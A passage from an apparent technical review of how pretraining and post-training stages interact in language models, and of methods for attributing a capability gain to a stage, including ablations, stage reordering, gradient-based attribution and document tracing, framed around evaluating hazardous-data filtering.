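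A gain after RL is not necessarily due to memorisation. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for the parts of the network that retrieve memorised answers, and it classifies a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before RL and right afterwards. Any question that the model had learned to solve, rather than recall, would also meet this definition.

Contamination produces a real interaction between pretraining and RL, because pretraining stored the benchmark answers and RL made the model more likely to give them. But the score no longer measures the capability the evaluator cares about. Base swaps are especially prone to this error because the evaluator seldom knows what each company's pretraining data contained.

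It also affects attempts to make Llama respond to RL as Qwen does. *OctoThinker* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) tried this with mid-training. Wu and colleagues cite its result that mid-training Llama on high-quality mathematical text substantially improved the model both before and after RL. This is stronger evidence than swapping base models provides, because the original Llama and the mid-trained one share a tokenizer, a size and all their earlier training. But the scores could be better at both points because the effects of the two stages add. To show that the stages interact, one also needs to find that RL improves the mid-trained model more than the original, on tests that the mid-training text did not contain.

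### Changing how likely one behaviour is

Mid-training on billions of words changes many things in a model. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tried to change only the probability that a base model produces a particular line from a film. They fine-tuned one copy of each base model to make the line more likely and another to make it less likely, and left a third unchanged. They then trained all three copies with the same RL, which rewarded only responses that contained the exact line. The table shows how often each copy produced the line before and after RL.

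| Base model | Made likelier, % | Unmodified, % | Made less likely, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8 → 100.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8 → 99.6 | 3.5 → 99.9 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0 → 98.7 | 0.5 → 10.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0 → 92.5 | 0.3 → 0.7 | 0.0 → 0.0 |

RL raised the probability of the line from 3.5% to nearly 100%, but did not raise it when it started at zero. Each row covers one model, so size and tokenizer cannot explain the differences within a row. The fine-tuning that made the line more likely also included many other film quotes, so the fairest comparison is with the copy in the last column, which was also trained on those quotes.

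The sign of the interaction depends on the model. For Qwen3-1.7B, making the line more likely before RL increased RL's gain from 10 points to 85. For Qwen2-7B, it reduced the gain from 96 points to 71. RL took even the unmodified copy of Qwen2-7B to almost 100%, so a higher starting probability only left less room for improvement.

The amount needed also depends on the reward. Clay and colleagues ran a similar experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem. The model was right 3.9% of the time before RL and 10.2% after RL that rewarded only the final answer. Accuracy after RL rose to 92.2% when another model judged each attempt and gave partial credit for five steps of the solution. Clay and colleagues take this as evidence that RL can teach new behaviour if the reward is detailed enough. However, such a reward gives the model a good deal of information about the solution, and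 training and testing on one problem does not show that the improvement carries over to other problems.

The copy trained not to give the answer never gave it, even when the judge offered partial credit. But its average reward rose to about 0.6, the score the judge gave for completing all five steps without the right final answer, or for answering 118, a known near miss. The copy may have been working through nearly the whole problem and avoiding only the correct answer, 117. As with circuit breaking, suppressing an output doesn't necessarily remove the knowledge behind it, so a base model trained not to produce something is a poor stand-in for one that never learned it.

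Clay and colleagues also found that the effect of random rewards depends on the prompts used in RL. With 100 mathematics prompts, random rewards raised the mathematics scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. With 10,000 prompts from ordinary conversations, they barely changed its score on MATH and lowered it on AMC, another set of competition problems. The two sets of prompts differ in both topic and size, so the experiment does not show which matters.

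Training the fine-tuned version of OLMo 3 with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts cut its GSM8K score from 86% to about 32%. Clay and colleagues think such narrow training strengthens whatever answers a base model already prefers, which helps if they are right and hurts if they are wrong. This explanation fits OLMo 3 badly unless the training prompts were much harder than GSM8K, because a model that scores 86% mostly prefers right answers.

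### Predicting the gain from the base

A developer might predict what RL will do by first measuring the base model's probability of success, and Qu proposes two measurements for this. *Full-solution support* is whether the base model ever produces a complete correct solution within a realistic number of attempts. *Primitive coverage* is how reliably it performs each basic operation when asked for that operation alone, scored by its weakest operation. If both are high, RL should mainly make existing solutions more frequent. If coverage is high but support is low, the model needs practice in combining operations. If both are low, it probably has to learn some of the operations first.

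The test used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, wrapping from 9 to 0. Applying F and then G to 12345 gives 53451. Each problem needs two to four operations, including both F and G. Qu fine-tuned each of three small models in six ways, tested all 18 checkpoints on 150 problems with 64 attempts per problem, and then ran the same RL on each checkpoint with three seeds.

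Support was a good predictor of whether RL would work at all. Nine checkpoints solved at least one of the 150 problems before RL, and all nine improved. The other nine solved none, and eight of them still solved none afterwards. The exception was a Gemma model that went from zero to 47.6%. According to its training logs, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 RL training problems at least once in 64 attempts before RL. At that rate, a sample of 150 problems would include none that it had solved about 64% of the time, so a measured support of zero is weak evidence that RL will fail.

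Support predicts the final score better than it predicts the size of the gain. The gain was largest, at 68 points, for a checkpoint that could solve 53% of the problems in 64 attempts, and smaller for checkpoints well below or above this. Qu gives no statistic for the final score, but the table of results implies a rank correlation of 0.98 with support across the nine checkpoints that had some. The correlation with single-attempt accuracy before RL is 0.97, and the difference is too small to be meaningful with only nine checkpoints built from three models.

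The evidence for coverage is weaker. Some checkpoints that had seen G only inside combinations almost always failed when asked for G alone. They still used it correctly in some full solutions, and RL raised their scores to between 17% and 40%. Qu accepts that the experiments do not show coverage improves on predictions from support.

Support predicted the gain from RL but may not have caused it. The checkpoints with more support had also seen more examples of combined operations, and those examples could have helped RL in other ways, such as by teaching the layout of a long answer. Qu controlled the training, so causal claims about the training are easier to justify. Four of the six checkpoints form a crossed design, with and without training on G and with and without 100 combined examples. The table shows the share of problems solved in one attempt after RL.

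| Training before RL | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F and combined examples | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| F and G | 0% | 47.6% | 0% |
| F, G and combined examples | 45.2% | 97.9% | 31.1% |

For the two Qwen models, the whole gain is interaction, because neither training on G nor the combined examples produces any gain alone. For Gemma, the interaction is 50 points, and training on G also produces a large gain without the combined examples. The same training had different effects on different base models, even in this simple experiment. The three seeds vary only the RL stage, since Qu built each checkpoint once.

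### From a swap to a cause

Suppose a safety team applies one reasoning recipe to two open base models, and success on a hazardous task rises by 40 points in one and by 4 in the other. If the difference holds across several seeds, the team has learned that the recipe's effect depends on the base model. The team still doesn't know whether hazardous documents in the first model's pretraining data caused its larger gain. That model may instead have better reasoning habits, be better suited to the recipe's prompts, or have been trained on the test questions.

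Testing more base models adds less evidence when they come from the same family. The ten models in the *Spurious Rewards* experiments come from three families, and models in a family share much of their data, so they provide closer to three independent comparisons than ten. Three families are too few to separate the effects of data, tokenizer, mid-training and contamination.

The team could instead take one base model and change the property it suspects, as Gandhi and colleagues did with reasoning habits. Priming closed the gap between Llama and Qwen, which shows that the habits were enough to close it but doesn't prove that a lack of them caused all of it, because some other change might have closed it too. In the AIME experiment, for instance, partial credit raised the unmodified model to 92.2%, above the 85.9% that the copy with the boosted answer reached when RL rewarded only the final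 answer.

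## Removing and reordering post-training stages on one base model

Researchers can avoid the confounding in base swaps by keeping one base model and either leaving out one post-training stage at a time or running the same stages in a different order. Comparing each leave-one-out model with the fully trained model gives the effect of removing that stage. With two stages, these models and the base model fill all four cells of the crossed design. With three stages, they fill five of the eight cells, and the three models with only one stage are missing.

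### When order changes the score

Suppose two post-training stages give these invented scores:

| Stages, in order of training | Score, % |
|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| SFT | 20 |
| RL | 18 |
| SFT, then RL | 40 |
| RL, then SFT | 25 |

The set containing both stages has two scores, 40% and 25%, but the Shapley formula needs a single v(S) for each set, so it can't be applied as it stands.

The usual solution is to fix the training order and score every subset of stages in that order. With SFT first, the Shapley values are 16 points for SFT and 14 for RL. With RL first, they are 8.5 for SFT and 6.5 for RL. Each pair adds up to the gain of its own pipeline, but neither explains the 15-point difference between the pipelines. Both pipelines contain the same stages, so the difference comes from the order, and any rule that credits only stages cannot account for it.

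Fixing the order is reasonable for a developer who would never use another one. Studying order as well requires more models, because each ordering of each subset of stages is a separate pipeline. Two stages require 5 models instead of 4, three require 16 instead of 8, and four require 65 instead of 16.

### Distillation before and after RL

*Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied pipelines that include *on-policy distillation*. In this stage, a small student model writes answers and a larger teacher model assigns a probability to each token. Training makes a token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely otherwise. There is no reward for correct answers. The student was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, and the teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model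 that scored 42.1%. All scores are averages over six mathematics tests and one science test.

| Stages, in order of training | Score, % |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Distillation | 29.2 |
| RL | 38.5 |
| RL, then distillation | 28.4 |
| Distillation, then RL | 38.5–43.1 |

The same kind of distillation raised the base model's accuracy by 10 points but lowered the RL-trained model's by 10. The RL-trained model ended up with about the accuracy that distillation alone would have given it, as if distillation had erased what RL added. Its token probabilities moved closer to the teacher's throughout distillation, so the training objective improved while accuracy fell.

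The removal effect of distillation is −10.1 points when distillation comes after RL and between 0 and 4.6 points when it comes before. A safety team can't assume that leaving out a stage makes a model less capable.

Swapping the order of the stages also swapped their mathematics problems, because the first stage always used one set and the second stage used another. The choice of problems hardly mattered for distillation alone (28.8% with one set and 29.2% with the other), but it may matter more for RL. The range in the last row comes from starting RL at different points in distillation.

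### Training the teacher

Acikgoz and colleagues also applied RL to the teacher, which raised its accuracy from 42% to about 57%, and then distilled it into a fresh student. They combined this with a short SFT warm-up for the student:

| Score after distillation, % | No warm-up | SFT warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| Original teacher | 29.2 | 35.3 |
| Teacher after RL | 42.2 | 43.8 |

The interaction is −4.5 points, so the two preparations partly substitute for each other. Removing the warm-up reduces the 14.6-point gain by 1.6 points and removing the teacher's RL reduces it by 8.5, for a total of only 69% of the gain. Adding the warm-up alone gives 6.1 points and adding the teacher's RL alone gives 13.0, for a total of 131%.

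These figures are approximate because the cells also differ in other ways. The combined pipeline used 75 steps of warm-up on the improved teacher's solutions, while the 35.3% matches a run with 150 steps on the original teacher's solutions. The published settings also allow the prepared students 8,192 tokens per answer during distillation, compared with 4,096 in the main runs that appear to be the source of the 29.2%.

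Without the warm-up, the teacher's RL made a difference of about 13 points, even though it never changed the student's weights directly. A list of the student's own training stages would omit the teacher's RL, so a developer attributing a distilled model's capability may have to include stages from another model's training.

### Equal scores before RL, different scores after

The most important result for attribution comes from Acikgoz and colleagues, who compared two ways of preparing the 4-billion-parameter student for RL. One set of checkpoints came from SFT on the teacher's correct solutions, and the other from distillation with the same teacher. Before RL, their accuracies overlapped, with the SFT checkpoints slightly ahead on average. After the same 260 steps of RL, the SFT checkpoints reached 33.4–36.8% and the distilled ones 38.5–43.1%. The SFT checkpoints had mostly stopped improving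 by step 100, while the distilled ones were still improving at the end.

The gap of around 5 points appeared only after RL. Akter and colleagues reported a similar latent effect of curated pretraining data.

Distillation may have helped by leaving the student with more varied answers for RL to choose from, but the variety of answers also overlapped between the two groups, and some SFT checkpoints with more variety still finished lower. Acikgoz and colleagues suggest, but don't claim to have shown, that distillation helps because it trains on the student's own attempts, as RL does.

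Distilled checkpoints also scored higher after RL for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. This is weaker evidence that they respond differently to RL, because they already scored higher before RL. The ranges for all three models cover different checkpoints, not repeated runs with new seeds.

### Chess models that looked alike before RL

In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) varied the SFT data and then applied RL. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which proposed a legal chess move only 8% of the time. They fine-tuned it on nine data mixtures of 15 million tokens each, then ran RL on about 8,000 chess problems. The RL was the same for every mixture except one, for which it used one type of problem instead of four.

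Three measurements taken before RL correlated with a higher average score after it: the model's average score on the chess tasks, the share of legal moves among those mentioned in its reasoning, and the quality of that reasoning as rated by another language model. A developer could use these measurements to choose a checkpoint for RL, but like Qu's measure of support, they may predict the result without causing it. The study also included only nine mixtures and three longer runs.

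Two of the checkpoints each proposed legal moves 44% of the time before RL. After RL, the one trained on factual questions about the board reached 72%, and the one trained to name the best move reached 93%. The legal-move rate overstates the improvement in both, because trivial moves, such as pushing a pawn at the edge of the board, rose from 3–4% of answers to 40% for the first checkpoint and 31% for the second.

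Two of the longer runs are more closely matched, since each had 60 million tokens of SFT and the same RL on about 16,000 problems. One used mostly examples that gave a single best move. The other used mostly examples that gave the next four to six moves, counting both players', and an estimate of how the position would change.

| Before RL → after RL | Best-move data | Best-line data |
|---|---|---|
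| Proposes a legal move | 55% → 98% | 52% → 93% |
| Picks the best of five moves | 29% → 60% | 28% → 57% |
| Picks the worst of five moves | 33% → 58% | 33% → 62% |
| Moves mentioned in reasoning that are legal | 48% → 83% | 48% → 88% |
| Rated quality of reasoning (1–10) | 5.0 → 2.2 | 4.9 → 5.1 |

The models were nearly indistinguishable before RL and played about equally well after it. But the best-move model's reasoning had become much worse, and the model often chose a move that its reasoning did not support. Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that this model had learned to pick moves without reasoning in words, so its written reasoning may only have rationalised a move it had already chosen.

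The rating fell during RL, but the same RL caused no such drop after different SFT, so the poor reasoning is hard to attribute to either stage alone. Attributing a capability to one stage has the same problem. The size of the effect is uncertain because each model had one run and the rating model's scores correlated only moderately with the researchers' own ratings (0.57 and 0.39).

### Removing, reversing and merging three phases

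*SWE-Ladder* (2026) reports results for both removing and reordering stages in the same pipeline. It trains a 4-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs, using RL throughout to reward patches that pass the tests. A frozen copy of the starting model receives hints from the known fix and scores the tokens of the model being trained. The hints give the location of the fault in the first phase, the tests that reproduce the failure in the second, and the correct patch in the third. The "stages" are therefore phases of one RL run, lasting 30, 20 and 20 iterations.

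| Training | Issues solved, % |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6 |
| RL without hints | 10.4 |
| Location, reproduction, patch | 16.4 |
| Without location | 11.2 |
| Without reproduction | 13.2 |
| Without patch | 14.0 |
| Patch, reproduction, location | 11.4 |
| Reproduction, location, patch | 12.6 |
| All three kinds of hint at once | 12.4 |

The removal effects of 5.2, 3.2 and 2.4 points add up to 10.8 points, or 159% of the 6.8-point gain over the starting model. If the reference version is RL without hints, the gain is 6.0 points and the same effects add up to 180% of it.

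Reversing the phases lowers the score by 5.0 points, about as much as removing the most important phase. The reversed run included all three phases, yet it solved fewer issues than the runs that left out reproduction or patch hints. According to *SWE-Ladder*, this happens because the frozen copy can comment only on situations the student reaches, so hints about the patch help little until the student can find the faulty code.

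The test has 500 issues, so the difference between two of these scores has a standard error of about 2 points if their errors are independent. Reversing the order probably did lower the score, at least in these runs, but the ranking of the three phases is much less certain. Each pipeline was also trained only once, and another seed might change the scores further.

Order doesn't always matter this much. In *PilotRL*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models in three RL stages: following a plan written by a stronger model, writing plans, and doing both together. Swapping the first two stages lowered the average score from 69.6% to 68.5%, and merging all three lowered it to 67.3%. Both orders ended with the same joint training, which might have made up for most of the difference. But the *SWE-Ladder* run that began with reproduction also kept its usual last phase and still lost 3.8 points,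 so the effect of order has to be tested for each pipeline.

### Reading an ablation table

Papers on new training methods often include an ablation table, which lists the score after removing each component. If removing stage 2 lowers the score by 3 points, that is the removal effect in one pipeline, with one order and one set of recipes. Some papers instead add the stages one at a time and report each increase. *SWE-Ladder* has enough results to calculate both, because it also reports that 30 iterations with location hints alone solved 14.4% of issues.

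| Phase | Points gained when added in order | Points lost when removed |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| Reproduction | −0.4 | 3.2 |
| Patch | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Sum | 6.8 | 10.8 |

The reproduction phase looks useless in one column and more valuable than the patch phase in the other. The two columns agree on the last phase because removing it is the same as stopping training before it, provided the other phases keep their original lengths. Gains added in order always sum to the total, so the middle column's sum is not evidence that the phases contribute independently.

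The right-hand column can help someone choose which phase to drop from this pipeline, if the differences are larger than the noise. But the three removal effects sum to 159% of the 6.8-point improvement, so the 3.2 points for the reproduction phase don't show that it was responsible for 47% of the improvement. Readers also can't compare the 3.2 points with a removal effect from another paper to conclude which stage matters more in general, because the other stages and the test are different.

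The measured effect of removing a stage also depends on whether the other stages get its training time. When Lu and colleagues removed a stage in *PilotRL*, they gave each remaining stage two passes through the data to keep the total at four. Their removal effect therefore compares a stage with extra training on the others. Removing the location phase in *SWE-Ladder* frees 30 of 70 iterations. If the shorter pipeline ran for only 40, some of the 5.2-point difference may be due to less training. If the other phases ran for longer, the difference measures the same thing as the removal effect in *PilotRL*.

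The units of a reported drop can also be misleading. *PilotRL* reports a 1.58% drop from swapping its first two stages, but this is a percentage of the original score, which fell by 1.1 points. If a model's score on a hazardous task falls from 10% to 8%, one paper could report a loss of 2% and another a loss of 20%.

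## Estimating a stage's effect from a single training run

A developer can test a post-training stage by repeating only post-training, but testing part of pretraining means repeating nearly all of the training. At the speeds Ettinger and colleagues reported for Olmo 3, a developer could repeat post-training five times in the time it takes to train a second base model.

A developer in this position has one base model and several post-trained versions of it. In the running example, it can measure Y(1,0) and Y(1,1), whose difference is the removal effect of reasoning training. It can't measure Y(0,0) or Y(0,1) without a base model trained on filtered data, so it can't estimate the removal effect of the hazardous documents, the addition effect of either stage, or the interaction. It may credit post-training with the capability simply because post-training is the only stage it can vary.

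Mid-training is less of a problem if the developer saved the checkpoint from just before it, because applying the usual post-training to that checkpoint produces the missing model without mid-training. For pretraining, the developer can either do a second run or estimate the missing scores from records of the first.

### Following a skipped update through later training

Zhang and colleagues use a counterfactual in which the model skips one stage's updates and then goes through the later stages as usual. Subtracting the stage's updates from the final weights does not produce this counterfactual, because the later stages would have made different updates from a different starting point. *Revocable Learned State via Process Sidecars* (Sweeney, 2026) describes a model that learns private information in one stage and learns to refuse questions about it in the next. Subtracting the first update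 does not undo the first stage's learning, because the later training has "transported the memory direction".

Zhang and colleagues instead estimate how later training changes the difference between the two histories. If one history skips a single update, the two differ immediately afterwards by exactly that update, which the developer can record. In a model with one weight, trained by plain gradient descent, each step subtracts the learning rate η times the slope of the loss from the weight. If the weights in the two histories differ by a small amount w, the slopes differ by about hw, where h is the curvature of the loss, so after the next step the weights differ by about (1 − ηh)w.

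With η = 0.1 and h = 2, the difference shrinks by 20% at each step, and about 11% of it is left after ten steps. With h = −2, it grows by 20% at each step and is about six times as large after ten. Later training can therefore erase or magnify the effect of a skipped update.

A real model has many weights, so h becomes H, a matrix of curvatures called the Hessian. The method also tracks the optimizer's momentum v, a running total of past gradients, and weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero. If Δθ and Δv are the differences in weights and momentum between the two histories, each later step k changes them as follows:

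Δv_{k+1} = μ Δv_k + (H_k + λI) Δθ_k

Δθ_{k+1} = Δθ_k − η_k Δv_{k+1}

Here μ and λ set the strength of momentum and weight decay, and I is the identity matrix. Repeating this until the last step of training gives E, the estimated difference in the final weights. The dot product of E and the gradient of the test score gives the estimated change in that score. Zhang and colleagues add up these estimates for every update in the stage to get the stage's accountability attribution score, or AA-Score.

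E does not depend on the test question, so a developer can calculate it once and reuse it. The test score is the log-probability of the right answer, and a positive AA-Score means the stage made that answer more likely. A safety team would still have to convert this into a success rate, and we saw earlier that a change of scale can change the sign of an interaction.

The equations assume a simple optimizer, stochastic gradient descent with momentum. Developers usually train language models with Adam, which also rescales the update to each weight, so they would need a different version of the equations.

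### How the error grows

The method treats the effect of a small difference as proportional to its size, and this becomes less accurate as the histories move apart. Zhang and colleagues derive an upper bound on the error in a stage's estimated effect:

error ≤ ½ L D² e^(2ηΛn)

D is the combined size of the stage's updates, and n is the number of steps from the stage's first update to the end of training. η is the highest learning rate, and Λ measures how quickly nearby histories can drift apart. L depends mainly on the curvature of the loss and the test score, and it also grows with n.

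Doubling the size of a stage's updates quadruples the bound, and the bound grows exponentially with the number of later training steps. If ηΛ is 0.0001, the exponential factor is about 7 with 10,000 steps remaining and almost 500 million with 100,000. Pretraining comes first and makes the largest changes, so it has the weakest guarantee of any stage. The actual error could be far smaller than this worst-case bound, but the theory gives a developer no reason to trust an estimate for pretraining.

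The guarantee is strongest for late stages, where developers need it least. The saved checkpoints already give the exact effect of the last stage, and to measure the effect of the stage before it, the developer only has to rerun the last stage.

### Checks against retraining

Zhang and colleagues also retrained models with a stage skipped and compared the results with their estimates. The table shows the correlation between estimated and actual effects across test examples, for models trained in three successive stages.

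| Task | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits, rotated further at each stage) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| CelebA (blonde hair in photographs) | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays (enlarged hearts) | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

On MNIST, the average was 0.946, including two further tests in which they inserted a single new digit or mislabelled some of the data. A method for scoring individual training examples, which they adapted to stages, did almost as well there, averaging 0.942, but it scored only 0.42 on the last stage of CelebA.

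As expected from the bound, later stages are easier to estimate in the CelebA results, but in the X-ray results the last stage has the lowest correlation.

These models are very small by current standards. The MNIST network has three layers of 128 units, and the other image classifiers have roughly 8 to 22 million parameters. The CivilComments experiment used a Gemma-3 model of unstated size, and extra tests used Pythia language models with 70 to 410 million parameters. Training in the Pythia tests changed only small add-on matrices with fewer than 800,000 weights, and the skipped stage lasted 20 updates. The correlations in these tests were between 0.87 and 0.99.

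All the models except the MNIST network had been pretrained before the experiment, so their stages were short rounds of fine-tuning. The X-ray stages had only 40 updates each. The results therefore provide little evidence about the effect of skipping part of a language model's pretraining, and Zhang and colleagues call the method's use on large models an open question.

Correlation also doesn't measure whether the estimates are the right size. If every estimate were a tenth of the true effect, the correlation would be perfect. Such estimates could still help a team choose which stage to inspect, but not determine whether filtering removes 4 points or 44.

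The researchers did check the direction of the effects. They divided CelebA training into ten stages and scored each one for how much it taught the model to associate hair colour with gender. Skipping the two highest-scoring stages made the model rely on gender less, and skipping the lowest-scoring stage made it rely on gender more. Using the scores to choose which models to retrain seems sensible.

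The calculation can take longer than retraining. For the largest image model, ordinary training on 8,000 images took 907 seconds. Training while recording the information needed for attribution took 5,538 seconds, and the attribution itself took another 1,610. Retraining without the stage would have been several times faster. Most of the extra time went on saving data, but with the Pythia models the recording added only 10 to 20% to training time.

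For large models, the difficulty is the Hessian. The full propagation matrix for an 8-billion-parameter model would have about 2.6 × 10²⁰ entries. Zhang and colleagues suggest handling each layer separately, which is feasible but ignores how the layers affect one another.

### Why the scores cannot show an interaction

An AA-Score estimates a removal effect, because all the other stages stay in place. If the method worked perfectly on the invented hazard table, and we ignore the difference between log-probabilities and success rates, it would give 44 points to the hazardous documents and 40 to reasoning training. The score for a set of updates is the sum of their separate scores, so the estimate for removing both stages would be 84 points, although the actual effect is 48. We couldn't tell from the scores that an interaction caused the difference.

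The same problem can occur within a stage. Suppose a model has one weight, and each update halves the distance to the weight's best value. Two updates reduce the distance from 1 to 0.25, so skipping both increases the final distance by 0.75. Skipping only one leaves a distance of 0.5, an increase of 0.25. Adding the effects of skipping each one gives 0.5, less than the true effect of 0.75, because each update partly makes up for the loss of the other. With ten updates, the sum is only about 1% of the true effect.

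Real training is much less regular, so this example doesn't show how large the error would be in practice. But pretraining has an enormous number of updates that can partly replace one another. The error bound doesn't cover this problem, because it was proved for a version of the estimate that adds up the skipped updates before following them through later training. That version gives the exact answer in the example.

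A developer could estimate an interaction by applying the method twice to the same early stage. The stage's score estimates its addition effect when calculated for the base model and its removal effect when calculated for the model after RL. Subtracting the addition effect from the removal effect gives the interaction. In the two-update example, the first update's score is 0.5 before the second update and 0.25 after it, which gives the correct interaction of −0.25. Zhang and colleagues don't try this. The errors in both estimates would carry over into the result.

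The method also has difficulty with RL, because it assumes that later stages use the same training data in both histories. That is reasonable for the labelled data in the paper's experiments, but in RL the model writes its own training data. A model that had never seen the hazardous documents would write different attempts, and most of them might fail. Reusing the attempts recorded in the actual run would train it on a better-informed model's solutions, which is closer to distillation than to RL. The estimate would then miss the main reason that RL failed in the arithmetic experiments, which was a lack of successful attempts to reinforce.

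Filtering is also a different counterfactual from skipping a stage. Hazardous documents make up a small part of many batches, and skipping those batches would remove everything else in them too. Zhang and colleagues tested a similar case by adding poisoned images to an image classifier's training data. The scores clearly identified the poisoned batches when the poisoned images had batches to themselves, but did not separate poisoned from clean data well when every batch contained some. For such mixed batches, they recommend methods that score individual examples.

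### Shapley values along one run

Other methods divide credit among kinds of data that appear together in each batch. In *ShapleyLaw*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how much each language in a multilingual corpus helps a model with the others, so the players are languages. They pretrained 127 models, one for every combination of seven languages, to calculate exact Shapley values. They compared these values with In-Run Data Shapley estimates from a single run.

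The technique treats each update as a game. The payoff for a set of languages is how much the loss on a test language would fall if the update used only examples in those languages. It calculates each language's Shapley value in each game and adds up that language's values over the run.

In the simplest version, a language's credit for one update is the learning rate times the dot product of two gradients, one from its training examples and one from the test language. If both gradients point the same way, training on that language also helps with the test language. This version assumes that languages' contributions add, so it can't detect interactions between languages. Cao and colleagues describe a second-order version that includes interactions within a batch, but use the simpler one by default.

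The estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the exact values for models with 50 million parameters (excluding token embeddings) trained on 50 billion tokens. This is encouraging, but training on a language improves performance in that language far more than in the others. These large same-language effects probably account for part of the correlation, and the paper doesn't report the correlation without them.

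The two calculations also use different counterfactuals. The exact values come from comparing models trained from scratch on different sets of languages. The in-run values come from comparing possible next updates to the same model, so each counterfactual lasts for only one step. If one language makes another easier to learn later, the in-run calculation credits the improvement to the later language.

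This matters even more when the players are successive stages, because each update then belongs to only one stage, which gets all the credit for the update's effect. Adding up the exact payoffs over a stage gives the change in loss between the checkpoints before and after it, which is also the credit the stage gets when only the real order counts. A developer could use in-run Shapley values to divide credit among the kinds of data in a mid-training mixture, but for whole stages the saved checkpoints already provide the same information.

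### Tracing a capability to pretraining documents

In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) traced capabilities of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model to parts of its pretraining data. They sorted web documents by topic and format into 576 groups, such as questions and answers about social life, and sampled about 5.7 million documents. They compared the gradient each sampled document would produce in training with the gradient from a benchmark question. They then averaged the results within each group because scores for single documents are unreliable.

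The approximate counterfactual is how the model's predictions would change if a document counted slightly more in training. It may be a poor guide to the effect of removing a whole topic, which is a much larger change. A group's average score also doesn't reflect how many documents the group contains, and the largest group is more than 100,000 times the size of the smallest.

The researchers calculated the document gradients on the base model and the question gradients on the instruction-tuned model, which follows the question format more reliably. To connect the two, they replaced the curvature of the loss during fine-tuning with an identity matrix. This approximation is convenient, but it largely ignores how post-training changes a document's effect, which is what the safety team needs to know about the hazardous documents.

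The four benchmarks were SocialIQA, which tests social reasoning, ARC-Challenge, which tests science reasoning, and two parts of MMLU, one testing knowledge of social science and the other knowledge of science and engineering. The groups of documents that helped on SocialIQA were quite different from those that helped on the others. Across the 576 groups, SocialIQA scores correlated at no more than 0.22 with those for any other benchmark, while scores for the other three correlated with one another at 0.76 to 0.86. The most helpful group for SocialIQA consisted of documents about literature in a customer-support format.

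Matlin and colleagues describe such scores as associations and tested them with *unlearning*, which trains a model to forget chosen documents. For each topic, they made the base model forget either the documents with the highest scores or random ones from the same topic. The study's project page, *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), gives the extra loss of accuracy from forgetting the high-scoring documents:

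| Benchmark | Median extra loss, points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 1.60 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU, science and engineering | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social science | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The test clearly supports the scores for only one of the four benchmarks. For ARC-Challenge, the benchmark closest to the running case, forgetting the high-scoring documents did slightly less harm than forgetting random ones. A safety team should therefore hesitate to choose documents for filtering based on these scores alone.

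The study took about 37,000 GPU-hours. Each *Deep Ignorance* base model took around 15,000, so on similar hardware the same compute could have trained two filtered base models of about that size. Retraining Olmo 3 would have taken far more, because its pretraining used roughly ten times as many tokens. Tracing also requires the original data. Ai2, the institute behind Olmo, notes that this kind of work has so far mostly been done inside large laboratories that keep their data and checkpoints private.

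Unlearning gives a different counterfactual from the filtered base: a model that saw the documents and was then trained further to suppress them. A developer could substitute this model for the filtered base and give it the usual reasoning training to estimate Y(0,1), which would take one more post-training run. Matlin and colleagues stopped at the base model, so their results don't include this score.

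The estimate could be wrong in either direction. If reasoning training brings the suppressed knowledge back, as fine-tuning did after circuit breaking, the substitute will score too high and filtering will look less effective than it is. If unlearning also damages the model's general abilities, the substitute will score too low. To help show how much of the drop is general damage, researchers could put a second copy of the base model through the same steps with random documents from the same topic, as Matlin and colleagues did.
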